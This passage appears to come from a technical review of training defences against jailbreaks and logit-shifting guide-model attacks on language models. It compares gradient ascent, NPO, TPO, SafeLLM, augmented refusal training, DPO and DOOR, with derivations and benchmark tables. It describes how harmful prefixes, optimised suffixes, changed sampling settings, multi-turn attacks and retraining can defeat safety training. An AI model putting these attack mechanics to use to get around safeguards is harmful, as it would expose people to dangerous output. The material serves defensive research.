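| AdvBench | Harm score | 3.36 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| SALAD-Bench | ASR | 94.6% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| SALAD-Bench | Harm score | 2.29 | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| SORRY-Bench | ASR | 94.1% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm score | 2.37 | 2.82 | 2.97 |

The large models add at most three points to the ASR, but the 70B model adds between 0.54 and 1.03 to the harm score. A defence should aim to bring this addition to zero:

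$$\text{added harm} = \text{harm of the attacked strong model} - \text{harm of the guide alone}.$$

The ASR doesn't reliably show whether a defence has achieved this. After gradient ascent, the guide-model attack probably still succeeded on 89% to 94% of requests, which is below the guide's own 96.5% on AdvBench. Judged only by ASR, the attacker would do better to use the guide alone. But the large model's answers may still have been more harmful than the guide's, which the ASR doesn't measure.

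How much the large model adds also depends on the guide. A pruned guide with 1.3 billion parameters still raised the ASR on Llama-2-70B-Chat to 74.0%, and a guide this small presumably contains less knowledge, which leaves more for the large model to contribute. The most informative test requests are therefore those that the guide answers badly by itself, because even a perfect defence of the large model prevents little harm on requests that the guide answers well.

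### When a wider contrast helps the attacker

Widening the margin can also create a risk. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers can use the contrast between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version to produce harmful output, and that stronger safety training increases the potential for harm. A defence that pushes a model further from its pretrained version may therefore make the model safer by itself but more dangerous when an attacker has both versions. Developers of open-weight models often publish both, and they can't recall copies already downloaded. They would need to assess what someone could do with the two models together, as well as how well the new model refuses. Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary safety training, so how much a later round of gradient ascent adds to this risk remains an open question.

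A similar problem can arise within a family of models, because a guide-model attack also uses the difference between an unsafe small model and a safe one. Suppose a developer widens the margins of the large model and the safe small model by the same amount, but the unsafe small model is unchanged. At an attack strength of 1, the shift then grows by as much as the large model's margin, so the defence gains nothing. Zhao and colleagues applied gradient ascent only to the 13B model, so their test does not cover this case. A developer who defends a whole family should test the large model against shifts derived from both the defended small models and the original ones.

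## Penalties that stop growing: replacements for plain gradient ascent

A developer who wants wider margins than 100 steps of gradient ascent provide could train for longer, but plain ascent doesn't stop on its own. The loss it raises has no upper limit, because a harmful answer's probability can always get smaller. The updates don't shrink to zero either, since each step still lowers a harmful token's logit by almost the full step size $\eta$ once the token is rare.

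### Catastrophic collapse

*Negative Preference Optimization* tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the full set, then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of the authors. The model's utility score, which measures its general abilities and real-world knowledge, quickly fell to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish.

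The standard for forgetting was a second model that had never been trained on the ten authors. A statistical test compared the two models' outputs, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. By this measure, ascent improved for a short time and then got much worse, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that was never trained on an author. With only two authors to forget, the best result came at the sixth update. The best stopping point varied from case to case with no visible pattern, which makes it hard for developers to stop training at the right moment.

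### The NPO loss and its gradient

The paper's remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is a modification of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the preferred one and the rejected one. NPO leaves out the preferred answer. Let $r$ be the probability of a harmful answer $y$ to a question $q$ relative to its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training:

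$$r = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^\beta\right).$$

The developer chooses the positive constant $\beta$. Training starts at $r=1$, where the loss is $(2/\beta)\ln 2$, or about 2.8 for $\beta = 0.5$. As the harmful answer becomes less likely, $r^\beta$ and the loss both approach zero. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas the negated loss in plain ascent can fall without limit.

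The gradient follows from the chain rule. Since $r^\beta = e^{\beta \ln r}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\ln r$ is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla \ln r$ equals $\nabla \ln P_\theta(y\mid q)$, which is exactly the gradient that plain ascent uses. Therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \ln P_\theta(y\mid q).$$

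NPO is plain ascent with a weight in front. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes rarer.

| Harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model ($r$) | Weight at $\beta = 0.5$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed $r$, so the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes plain ascent.

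Because $r$ is computed over the whole answer, the penalty can nearly vanish while the answer is still easy to reach by shifting the logits. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and training makes each of them 5% less likely. Then $r$ is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, and at $\beta=0.5$ the weight has fallen to about 0.01, although every token is nearly as easy to reach as before. The penalty also nearly vanishes if training makes the first token 10,000 times less likely and leaves the others alone, which would repeat the weakness of ordinary safety training.

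The second outcome seems closer to what happens. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, compared the next-token probabilities of several trained models with those of the original model on malicious questions. NPO and DPO had changed the probabilities mainly at the first few tokens.

### Slower collapse means slower gains in margin

*Negative Preference Optimization* also proves a result for logistic regression, a simple setting where a classifier computes a single logit from its input. The change in the logits of the examples to be forgotten grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under plain ascent, but only like $\ln t$ under NPO.

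The paper presents the slower growth as an advantage, and for the model's other abilities it is one. But a defence against shifted logits depends on moving the logits. A rough calculation shows the cost. Let $u$ be the rise in the loss on a harmful answer, and suppose that plain ascent raises it by 1 per unit of training. With the NPO weight, reaching $u$ takes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(u + \frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta}\right)$$

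units. At $\beta = 0.5$, a rise of 4.6, which makes the answer 100 times rarer, takes about 11 units. A rise of 9.2 takes about 104, so the second 4.6 takes eight times as long as the first. At $\beta = 0.1$, the whole 9.2 takes only 12 units, but the penalty then hardly differs from plain ascent over that range. A developer who chooses a large $\beta$ to protect the model's abilities also limits how much margin a realistic amount of training can add, while an attacker can increase the shift for free.

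The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients and so partly undoes the shrinking of a penalty. Even so, only NPO and its variants achieved meaningful forgetting when there were ten authors to forget. With twenty authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

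### Why one test found almost no damage

In the 100-step test, Llama-2-13B-Chat lost less than one point on school mathematics problems. In the dual-objective paper, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found substantial drops on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and concluded that developers should not use plain ascent for safety training. The two papers disagree even though Xuandong Zhao is the first author of both. Two of the inventors of NPO also co-wrote the dual-objective paper, which uses NPO in its method.

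| | 100-step test | *Negative Preference Optimization* | Zhao and colleagues, dual-objective paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Answers to suppress | 200, harmful | 200, about fictitious authors | 400, harmful |
| Updates | 100 | about 60 | 2,000 or more |
| Learning rate | not reported | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Effect of plain ascent | mathematics score nearly unchanged | utility fell to zero | substantial drops on HellaSwag and MMLU |

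The update counts in the last two columns follow from ten passes through the data with batches of 32 and 2 examples. Longer training could explain the damage in the dual-objective paper, which used at least twenty times as many updates as the 100-step test, but not the collapse on TOFU, where training used fewer updates than that test and the same number of examples.

The most likely explanation is that the 100 steps were small. The defence's weak effect on the guide-model attack suggests that they didn't change the model much, which would explain why the defence both gave little protection and did little damage to benchmark performance. The larger model and the different benchmarks may also have contributed. HellaSwag is usually scored by the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made endings, so distortions can affect its scores before they spoil a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

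The 100-step test is therefore weak evidence that plain ascent is harmless. Showing that it is harmless would require training until the attack fails and then measuring the model's abilities.

### The retain loss

Most methods add a second term to protect those abilities. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on harmless examples, and Zhao and colleagues combine it with the safety loss as

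$$L = \alpha L_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{retain}}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight, and took 400 of these examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Yao and colleagues used a common alternative, which penalises any change in the model's predictions on harmless text.

The retain loss works better with a penalty that fades. When training on harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary text, the retain loss rises and its gradient counteracts the damage. The gradient from plain ascent stays strong, so the two can balance only once the damage is large. The NPO gradient weakens, so the retain loss gradually outweighs it. In a small synthetic classification task in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model trained with ascent and a retain loss kept drifting away on the retain data throughout 2,000 steps, while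 the drift levelled off with NPO and a retain loss.

NPO also needs the retain loss. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on MUSE, a benchmark that requires forgetting much longer texts. The scores below are for knowledge that the model should have kept.

| Method | News articles | Harry Potter books |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6 | 69.4 |
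| Plain ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain ascent with retain loss | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 42.4 | 10.6 |

NPO delays collapse, but it didn't prevent it here, and on the books even the combination lost most of the knowledge.

Putting more weight on the retain loss can improve forgetting as well as utility. *Negative Preference Optimization* varied this weight from 0 to 5 on TOFU, with the weight of NPO fixed at 1. Utility rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. The paper conjectures that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model responds like one that had never seen them. The best weight depends on how much there is to forget. The researchers used 5 to forget half of the authors in the dataset and 12 to forget 90% of them.

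For a jailbreak defence, the choice of harmless examples probably matters as much as their weight in the loss. The retain loss penalises only damage that shows up on these examples, and a few hundred everyday instructions contain few requests that sound dangerous but aren't. A developer who wants to limit over-refusal should include such requests.

### Whether ascent can make a model forget at all

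A more fundamental objection is that gradient ascent can't make an overparameterised model, one with more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data, forget. Whether this is true depends on what forgetting means. In unlearning research, a model has forgotten some examples when it behaves like a model trained without them.

By this definition, the theorem on divergence speed supports the objection. It covers an overparameterised case, with at least as many weights as examples to forget and linearly independent inputs, so training can move each example's logit separately. Because the logits grow in proportion to the number of steps, plain ascent can pass close to a retrained model with finite logits but can't settle on one.

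A step in the proof suggests another obstacle to matching retraining with plain ascent. In logistic regression, every ascent update changes the weights by a combination of the forgotten examples' inputs. Unless these inputs are orthogonal to the remaining examples' inputs (every dot product between the two groups is zero), retraining without the forgotten examples generally also changes how much the remaining examples contribute, which shifts the weights along their inputs too. Plain ascent can't make this second change, but a retain loss can.

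These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The model is a two-class classifier, the inputs have bounded length, and the inputs to be forgotten are nearly orthogonal to one another. Training uses the gradient over all of these examples at once and no retain loss. Language models share weights between very similar texts, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It also gives no reason to prefer NPO for keeping logits bounded, because the NPO logits also grow without limit, though much more slowly.

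A jailbreak defence doesn't have to meet this definition either. A developer needs harmful answers to be very unlikely, whether or not the model resembles one that was never trained on them.

### Penalising only some of the tokens

A harmful answer consists largely of ordinary words, and lowering the probability of all of them makes the model worse at writing ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide each text to be forgotten into unwanted words and general words. GPT-4 can sort them, or a small model can try to guess each word from its context, and the words it guesses correctly count as general.

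The training objective, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), has two terms. One is ordinary training loss on the general words. The other lowers the logits of the unwanted words, using a penalty shaped like NPO:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{-\beta(\bar z_{\text{ref}}-\bar z_\theta)}\right).$$

Here $\bar z_\theta$ is the average logit of the unwanted tokens in the model being trained, and $\bar z_{\text{ref}}$ is the same average in the reference model. NPO lowers the probabilities of unwanted tokens, which training can do by raising the logits of other tokens. But the TPO penalty acts only on the unwanted tokens' own logits.

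In the earlier three-token example of a reply that already contains a harmful prefix, ten steps of plain ascent left the refusal's probability at about 1%. If training lowers only the penalised logit, the refusal and the second harmful wording keep their original ratio of one to four, so the refusal can rise to 20%, but the model still usually continues with harmful text. Training can also satisfy the penalty by lowering all logits by the same amount, which doesn't change any probability, and the loss on the general words wouldn't reveal this.

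On TOFU, with ten authors to forget, NPO without a retain loss cut the utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. Zhou and colleagues report that TPO preserved over 85% of utility in this test and 70% with twenty authors, where it also achieved the best forgetting of any method.

TPO's results on MUSE are less impressive. On the news articles, TPO with a retain loss kept about as much other knowledge as NPO did (43.7 against 42.4). But its score for knowledge of the articles it was supposed to forget fell only from 63.7 to 54.7, while NPO's fell to 45.0. A model trained without those articles scored 31.7. So TPO preserves other knowledge partly because it forgets less.

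These tests concern private and copyrighted text, and the method may not carry over to harmful answers, where the harm often lies in a sequence of steps rather than in single words. A more serious problem is that the opening words of a compliant answer are easy to guess from context. The sorting would therefore tend to classify them as general, and the second term would train the model to write them. This could shrink the margin at the positions where safety training had widened it.

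### Editing a few layers towards a target

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, avoid repeated ascent steps. Their method first scores a reply for harmfulness, using an outside classifier and the model's own judgement. It then finds the token that contributes most to the harm, and the layers whose removal would make that token least likely. The edit applies to the output weights $W$ of the feedforward parts of those layers, which transform the representation of each token separately. Li and colleagues choose the change $\Delta$ by solving

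$$\min_\Delta \lVert (W+\Delta)K_h - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \Delta K_b\rVert \le \theta\,\lVert K_b\rVert.$$

$K_h$ contains the inputs to these weights when the model writes the harmful token, and $V$ is the output that the edit should produce instead. $K_b$ contains the inputs for benign text, and in this formula $\theta$ limits how far their outputs may change relative to the size of those inputs. Unlike plain ascent, the edit has a stopping point because the problem has a best solution.

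The limit controls the trade-off between safety and ability. Li and colleagues report these results for Vicuna-7B. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model won on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness.

| Limit $\theta$ | ASR with jailbreak prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.1% | 66.6% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 67.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 45.8% |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 gained less than two points of ASR and cost 23 points of win rate.

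Their measurements are further evidence that the loss is a poor guide to behaviour. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so unlikely text has a high perplexity. After DPO, Vicuna's perplexity on harmful text was about 29,000, and its attack success rate (ASR) on the training requests with jailbreak prompts was 6.2%. With SafeLLM, the perplexity was 2.9 billion, 100,000 times as high, but the ASR was only two percentage points lower, at 4.2%.

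The closest earlier method is *Safe Unlearning*, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2024, three months after NPO. It combines a fading form of gradient ascent on harmful answers with training on safe replies and a term that preserves general performance. It had the main components of later objectives and used no jailbreak prompts in training. Li and colleagues tested it alongside their own method, SafeLLM, and claim that SafeLLM had the lowest ASR throughout. But on harmful questions from StrongReject with jailbreak prompts, *Safe Unlearning* had a lower ASR on Llama 2, at 6.9% against 7.9%. SafeLLM's ASR was 0.7 points lower on Vicuna and 0.3 points lower on GPT-J. These gaps are too small to show that editing layers is better than the older combination of losses.

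The judge may also be unreliable. It rated the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat as fulfilling 37% of the AdvBench requests without any jailbreak, whereas the phrase list in the guide-model paper gave 1.3% for the 13B version. The attacks were all prompts, so the results don't show how an edited model responds to shifted logits.

### Blocking weights that would only hide the answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, restrict which weights training may change. They argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce a harmful answer largely intact and turns previously inactive weights into suppressors. A little further training can then disable the suppressors and bring the answer back.

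To prevent this, they estimate the contribution of each weight $\theta_i$ to a harmful answer by

$$A_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ln P_\theta(y\mid q)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

A positive value means that the weight promotes the answer. Their method multiplies the unlearning gradient for each weight by two factors:

$$\frac{1}{1+a f_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+b h_i}.$$

In the first factor, $f_i$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on harmless text are to the weight. In the second, $h_i$ is 1 if $A_i$ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how strict the restrictions are. With a finite $b$, the second factor only slows the creation of suppressors, although Li and colleagues write that it prohibits it. At $b = 9$, for example, a restricted weight still moves at a tenth of its normal speed.

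They tested the method on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, where low accuracy is the goal. They then retrained each model on 20% of the material it was supposed to forget. The results for Qwen2.5-3B include CIR, an earlier method that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful facts.

| Method | Biology, before and after retraining | Cybersecurity, before and after retraining |
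|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 36.7%, 42.3% | 37.4%, 45.1% |
| CIR | 31.4%, 32.3% | 31.3%, 31.5% |
| Dual-constrained erasure | 30.9%, 31.5% | 29.8%, 31.0% |

Retraining undid even more of plain ascent's effect on Llama-3-8B, raising accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 35.4% to 59.6%. This is further evidence against using plain ascent for open-weight models, which an attacker can retrain.

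The advantage of the new restrictions is much less clear. In these tests, Li and colleagues applied them to the CIR loss instead of plain ascent, so the right comparison is with CIR alone. Compared with that, the restrictions lowered accuracy after retraining by 0.8 points in biology and 0.5 in cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity score rebounded more with them than without. When the restrictions filter plain ascent, as in the paper's experiments on harmful replies, they limit which weights move, but the loss still has no upper limit and the developer still has to decide when to stop.

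## Training the model to refuse after a harmful beginning

Plain ascent and NPO make harmful answers less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, so probability can shift to other harmful wordings. A developer can avoid this by training the model to write a refusal after a harmful beginning, where ordinary safety training has little effect.

### Why ordinary refusal training stops at the first words

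In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. It answered 68.6% of them harmfully. When they started its reply with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach it the opening to make it appear safe.

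The usual training data don't correct this. People who write example replies don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through a sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies, and once those replies open with a refusal, harmful beginnings rarely occur and so rarely get a low score.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the gradient, which is small at positions where the model already gives the correct token a high probability. They measured the probability that pretrained Llama models gave each token of ready-made refusals and harmful answers. In both cases, it rose sharply after the first few positions, so the later words of a refusal contribute little to training. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but they treat values around 0.5 as high for real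 text, so the effect is weaker in practice than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes safety failures to gradients that concentrate on some positions and leave others undertrained.

### Starting the reply with a harmful prefix

Qi and colleagues changed the training data. Each of their 256 safety examples contains a harmful request $q$, a harmful answer $y^h$ and a refusal $y^s$. They copy the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer into the model's reply and train the model to refuse from there:

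$$L = -\alpha \ln P_\theta(y^s \mid q, y^h_{\le k}) - (1-\alpha)\ln P_\theta(y' \mid q').$$

$k$ is 0 in half of the cases, which gives ordinary refusal training, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The second term is a retain loss on harmless instructions $q'$, with answers $y'$ that the model generated before the training. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2.

The first term works differently from a penalty on harmful answers. At a single position, a step of descent on the refusal loss changes the logits by

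$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,(e_s - p),$$

where $e_s$ has a 1 at the refusal token and 0 everywhere else. The refusal's logit rises by $\eta(1-p_s)$, and every other token's logit falls by $\eta$ times its probability. In the three-token example after a harmful prefix, one step with $\eta = 1$ raises the refusal from 2% to 11%, and ten steps raise it to 92%. Both harmful wordings become rarer, although neither appears in the loss at that position. The developer therefore doesn't have to list every paraphrase of the harmful continuation.

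Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in this way and measured these attack success rates:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prefix of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prefix of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

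The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Against attacks that change the sampling settings, the ASR dropped by 44 and 83 points, compared with 20 to 40 points for gradient ascent in the guide-model paper. The two experiments used different test procedures and Llama 2 models of different sizes, so they don't measure the exact advantage, but the difference is large.

Qi and colleagues did not test a guide-model attack, but others have since tested augmented refusal under manipulated logits. A rough estimate shows why later positions could matter against a guide. If every request were equally hard and refusal depended on a single position, the results for 40-token prefixes would correspond to a margin of −0.3 before training and 3.1 after. If the guide's shift had faded to 1 by that position, the attack would succeed 78% of the time on the original model and 11% of the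 time on the retrained model. An attacker would need a shift of about 3.3 at that position to get back to the original 57%.

### Where this training runs out

Longer prefixes weaken the protection. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful beginnings of up to thousands of tokens and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with augmented refusal training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore carried over partly to longer prefixes. It also did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The trained model's refusal rate there was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the original model.

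Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that runs while the model writes. At regular intervals, the defence inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and checks whether the model now refuses, or whether a simple classifier detects harm in the model's internal state. With the classifier, refusal stayed near 100% after prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. The defence could help when a provider runs the model on its own servers, but not when attackers run the weights themselves.

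Harmful text can also appear partway through a response. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random place in a refusal and found that the model could continue harmfully from it, even after many tokens of refusing. Training examples that always start with the harmful part don't cover this case. They therefore trained on harmful passages inserted throughout a refusal, choosing the ones from which the current model was most likely to continue harmfully. This improved robustness to insertions, and the model remained competitive against harmful prefixes and several common jailbreaks. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper by Qi and colleagues, likewise said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

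### Why DPO learns refusal weakly

DPO also names a refusal, as the preferred answer in each pair, but its loss depends only on the gap between that refusal and the harmful answer. Let $r_s$ and $r_h$ be the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer relative to the reference model. The gap is $G = \ln r_s - \ln r_h$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\left(1+e^{-\beta G}\right).$$

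Its derivative with respect to $G$ is $-\beta/(1+e^{\beta G})$, so a step of descent moves the weights along

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta G}}\Big(\nabla \ln P_\theta(y^s\mid q) - \nabla \ln P_\theta(y^h\mid q)\Big).$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{\beta G})$ is 0.5 at the start of training. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 0.09 when the gap $G$ is 4.6 and to 0.01 when the gap is 9.2. It does not depend on how likely the refusal is now.

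Suppose a model refuses 1% of the time after some harmful prefix, and training makes the listed harmful answer 10,000 times rarer without changing the refusal rate. The log-probability gap between the refusal and the harmful answer has then grown by 9.2, and DPO pushes the refusal up with only a fiftieth of its initial strength, even though the model still refuses just 1% of the time. Long answers reach such gaps easily, since making each token of a 200-token answer 5% less likely gives a gap of about 10. The refusal loss is not weighted by this gap, so its gradient fades only as the refusal becomes likely.

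DPO can even make the preferred answer rarer, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed. This couldn't happen at a single position if training set each logit separately. But a model computes the logit of token $i$ as $W_i \cdot x$, where $W_i$ is a fixed-length list of numbers for that token and $x$ is the model's representation of the text so far. When a DPO step changes $x$, the logits change in proportion to

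$$W_i\cdot(W_s - W_h).$$

A third token can gain more probability than the preferred one if its vector points further in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. This is most likely when the preferred and rejected tokens are similar. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

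In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term for the preferred answer. A refusal and a detailed harmful answer differ a lot, so similarity between answers should matter less in jailbreak training. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found in the dual-objective paper that their DPO model gave refusal tokens after a harmful prefix a lower probability than the original model did.

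Training in stages can extend DPO's effect to later tokens in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0. The staged models also resisted harmful prefixes better, though suppressing harmful tokens doesn't necessarily make a refusal likely. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead corrects a form of overfitting that it traces to an imbalance in how the model learns the preference data. *Suan* (2026) targets over-refusal and lost usefulness but leaves jailbreak tests to future work.

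### DOOR: a refusal loss plus a fading penalty

Zhao and colleagues separate the two tasks that DPO ties together. Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), adds the NPO penalty to augmented refusal training:

$$L_{\text{DOOR}} = -\ln P_\theta(y^s\mid q, y^h_{\le k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r_h^\beta\right).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after a harmful prefix of random length. The second applies the fading NPO penalty to the whole harmful answer, and the third is the retain loss described earlier. To obtain the harmful answers, the researchers trained a copy of the model to comply, using 110 examples. They generated the refusals with the original model and checked each pair by hand.

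They claim two advantages over DPO, both based on the gradient, but the gradient printed in the paper doesn't match the loss. Without the prefix, as in their analysis, differentiating the loss gives

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla\ln P_\theta(y^s\mid q) - w\,\nabla\ln P_\theta(y^h\mid q), \qquad w = \frac{2r_h^\beta}{1+r_h^\beta}.$$

The paper divides the left side by $\beta$, which doesn't follow from the loss, and omits the 2 in $w$. At a single position, the gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Substituting this gives

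$$-\nabla L_{\text{DOOR}} = \nabla z_s - w\,\nabla z_h - (1-w)\sum_i p_i\nabla z_i.$$

The first claimed advantage is that the refusal's logit always gets a push of strength 1, however wide the gap becomes. This still holds after the correction, but the sum also contains the refusal token, so the total push on its logit is $1-(1-w)p_s$. The total push fades when the harmful answer has become rare and the refusal is nearly certain, which is when a developer would want it to fade.

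The second claim is that the last term lowers all logits slightly, which may help the model refuse unfamiliar attacks. In the paper, this term starts with a factor of one half, but the correct factor, $1-w$, starts at zero and approaches 1 as the harmful answer becomes rarer. At the start, DOOR therefore moves the logits in the same direction as DPO. It raises the refusal token's logit, lowers the listed harmful token's logit and leaves the others unchanged. For example, the logit for a second harmful wording stays the same because ascent raises it exactly as much as refusal training lowers it. So this advantage appears only later in training, and it comes from the ordinary refusal loss.

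DOOR becomes almost the same as augmented refusal training once the NPO weight $w$ nearly vanishes. At the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used, this can happen early in training, as in the 200-token example. When it does, most of DOOR's protection comes from training the model to refuse after harmful prefixes.

### W-DOOR: more weight on the words that turn the answer

In the weighted version, W-DOOR, each refusal token has its own weight $\omega_t$ in the loss:

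$$-\sum_t \omega_t \ln P_\theta(y^s_t\mid q, y^h_{<k}, y^s_{<t}), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\frac{P_*(y^s_t)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^s_t)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

$P_*$ comes from a model with stronger safety training, in practice a DPO-trained one. Both probabilities depend on the preceding text. With $\tau = 5$, the value used in the main results, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model gets double weight. Tokens such as "cannot", which turn a harmful beginning into a refusal, received high weights, though the weights were somewhat noisy. Other values of $\tau$ and other weighting functions gave similar robustness.

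The printed W-DOOR loss also differs from DOOR in its penalty, which uses the ratio for each harmful token separately instead of for the whole answer. A token that has become 5% less likely still gets a weight of 0.99, so the penalty would last much longer at every position than in DOOR. Zhao and colleagues found that W-DOOR suppressed harmful tokens at later positions better than the other methods, and credit the refusal weights. If their code follows the printed formula, the per-token penalty could also explain this result. Their ablations don't isolate that change.

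### Results and how far they reach

On Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues compared their methods with DPO, Qi and colleagues' augmented refusal training, and two published defences. Representation Rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breakers, changes the model's internal representations to block harmful output. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to stop attackers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. The first two result columns show ASR, and the last shows the refusal rate on XSTest.

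| Model | After a harmful prefix | Multi-turn attack | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| RR | 33.8% | 21.3% | 40.4% |
| TAR | 53.6% | 51.1% | 30.2% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Augmented refusal training | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the gain against prefixes came with augmented refusal training. Adding the NPO penalty lowered the ASR by a further 1.6 points, and W-DOOR lowered it by another 2.1. Some of DPO's disadvantage might come from its training data, since the table doesn't show whether the DPO model was also trained on harmful prefixes. But in a separate comparison, adding such prefixes helped DPO less than it helped refusal training.

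The prefix test closely resembles the training. Its requests come from the part of SORRY-Bench that the researchers held out from training, and a model trained to comply wrote the prefixes, which were only 3 to 25 tokens long. The multi-turn attack, which leads up to a harmful request over several messages, differs more from the training, and none of the new methods did much against it. In the Llama test of 94 conversations, DOOR stopped three more attacks than the original model did, and W-DOOR stopped seven more.

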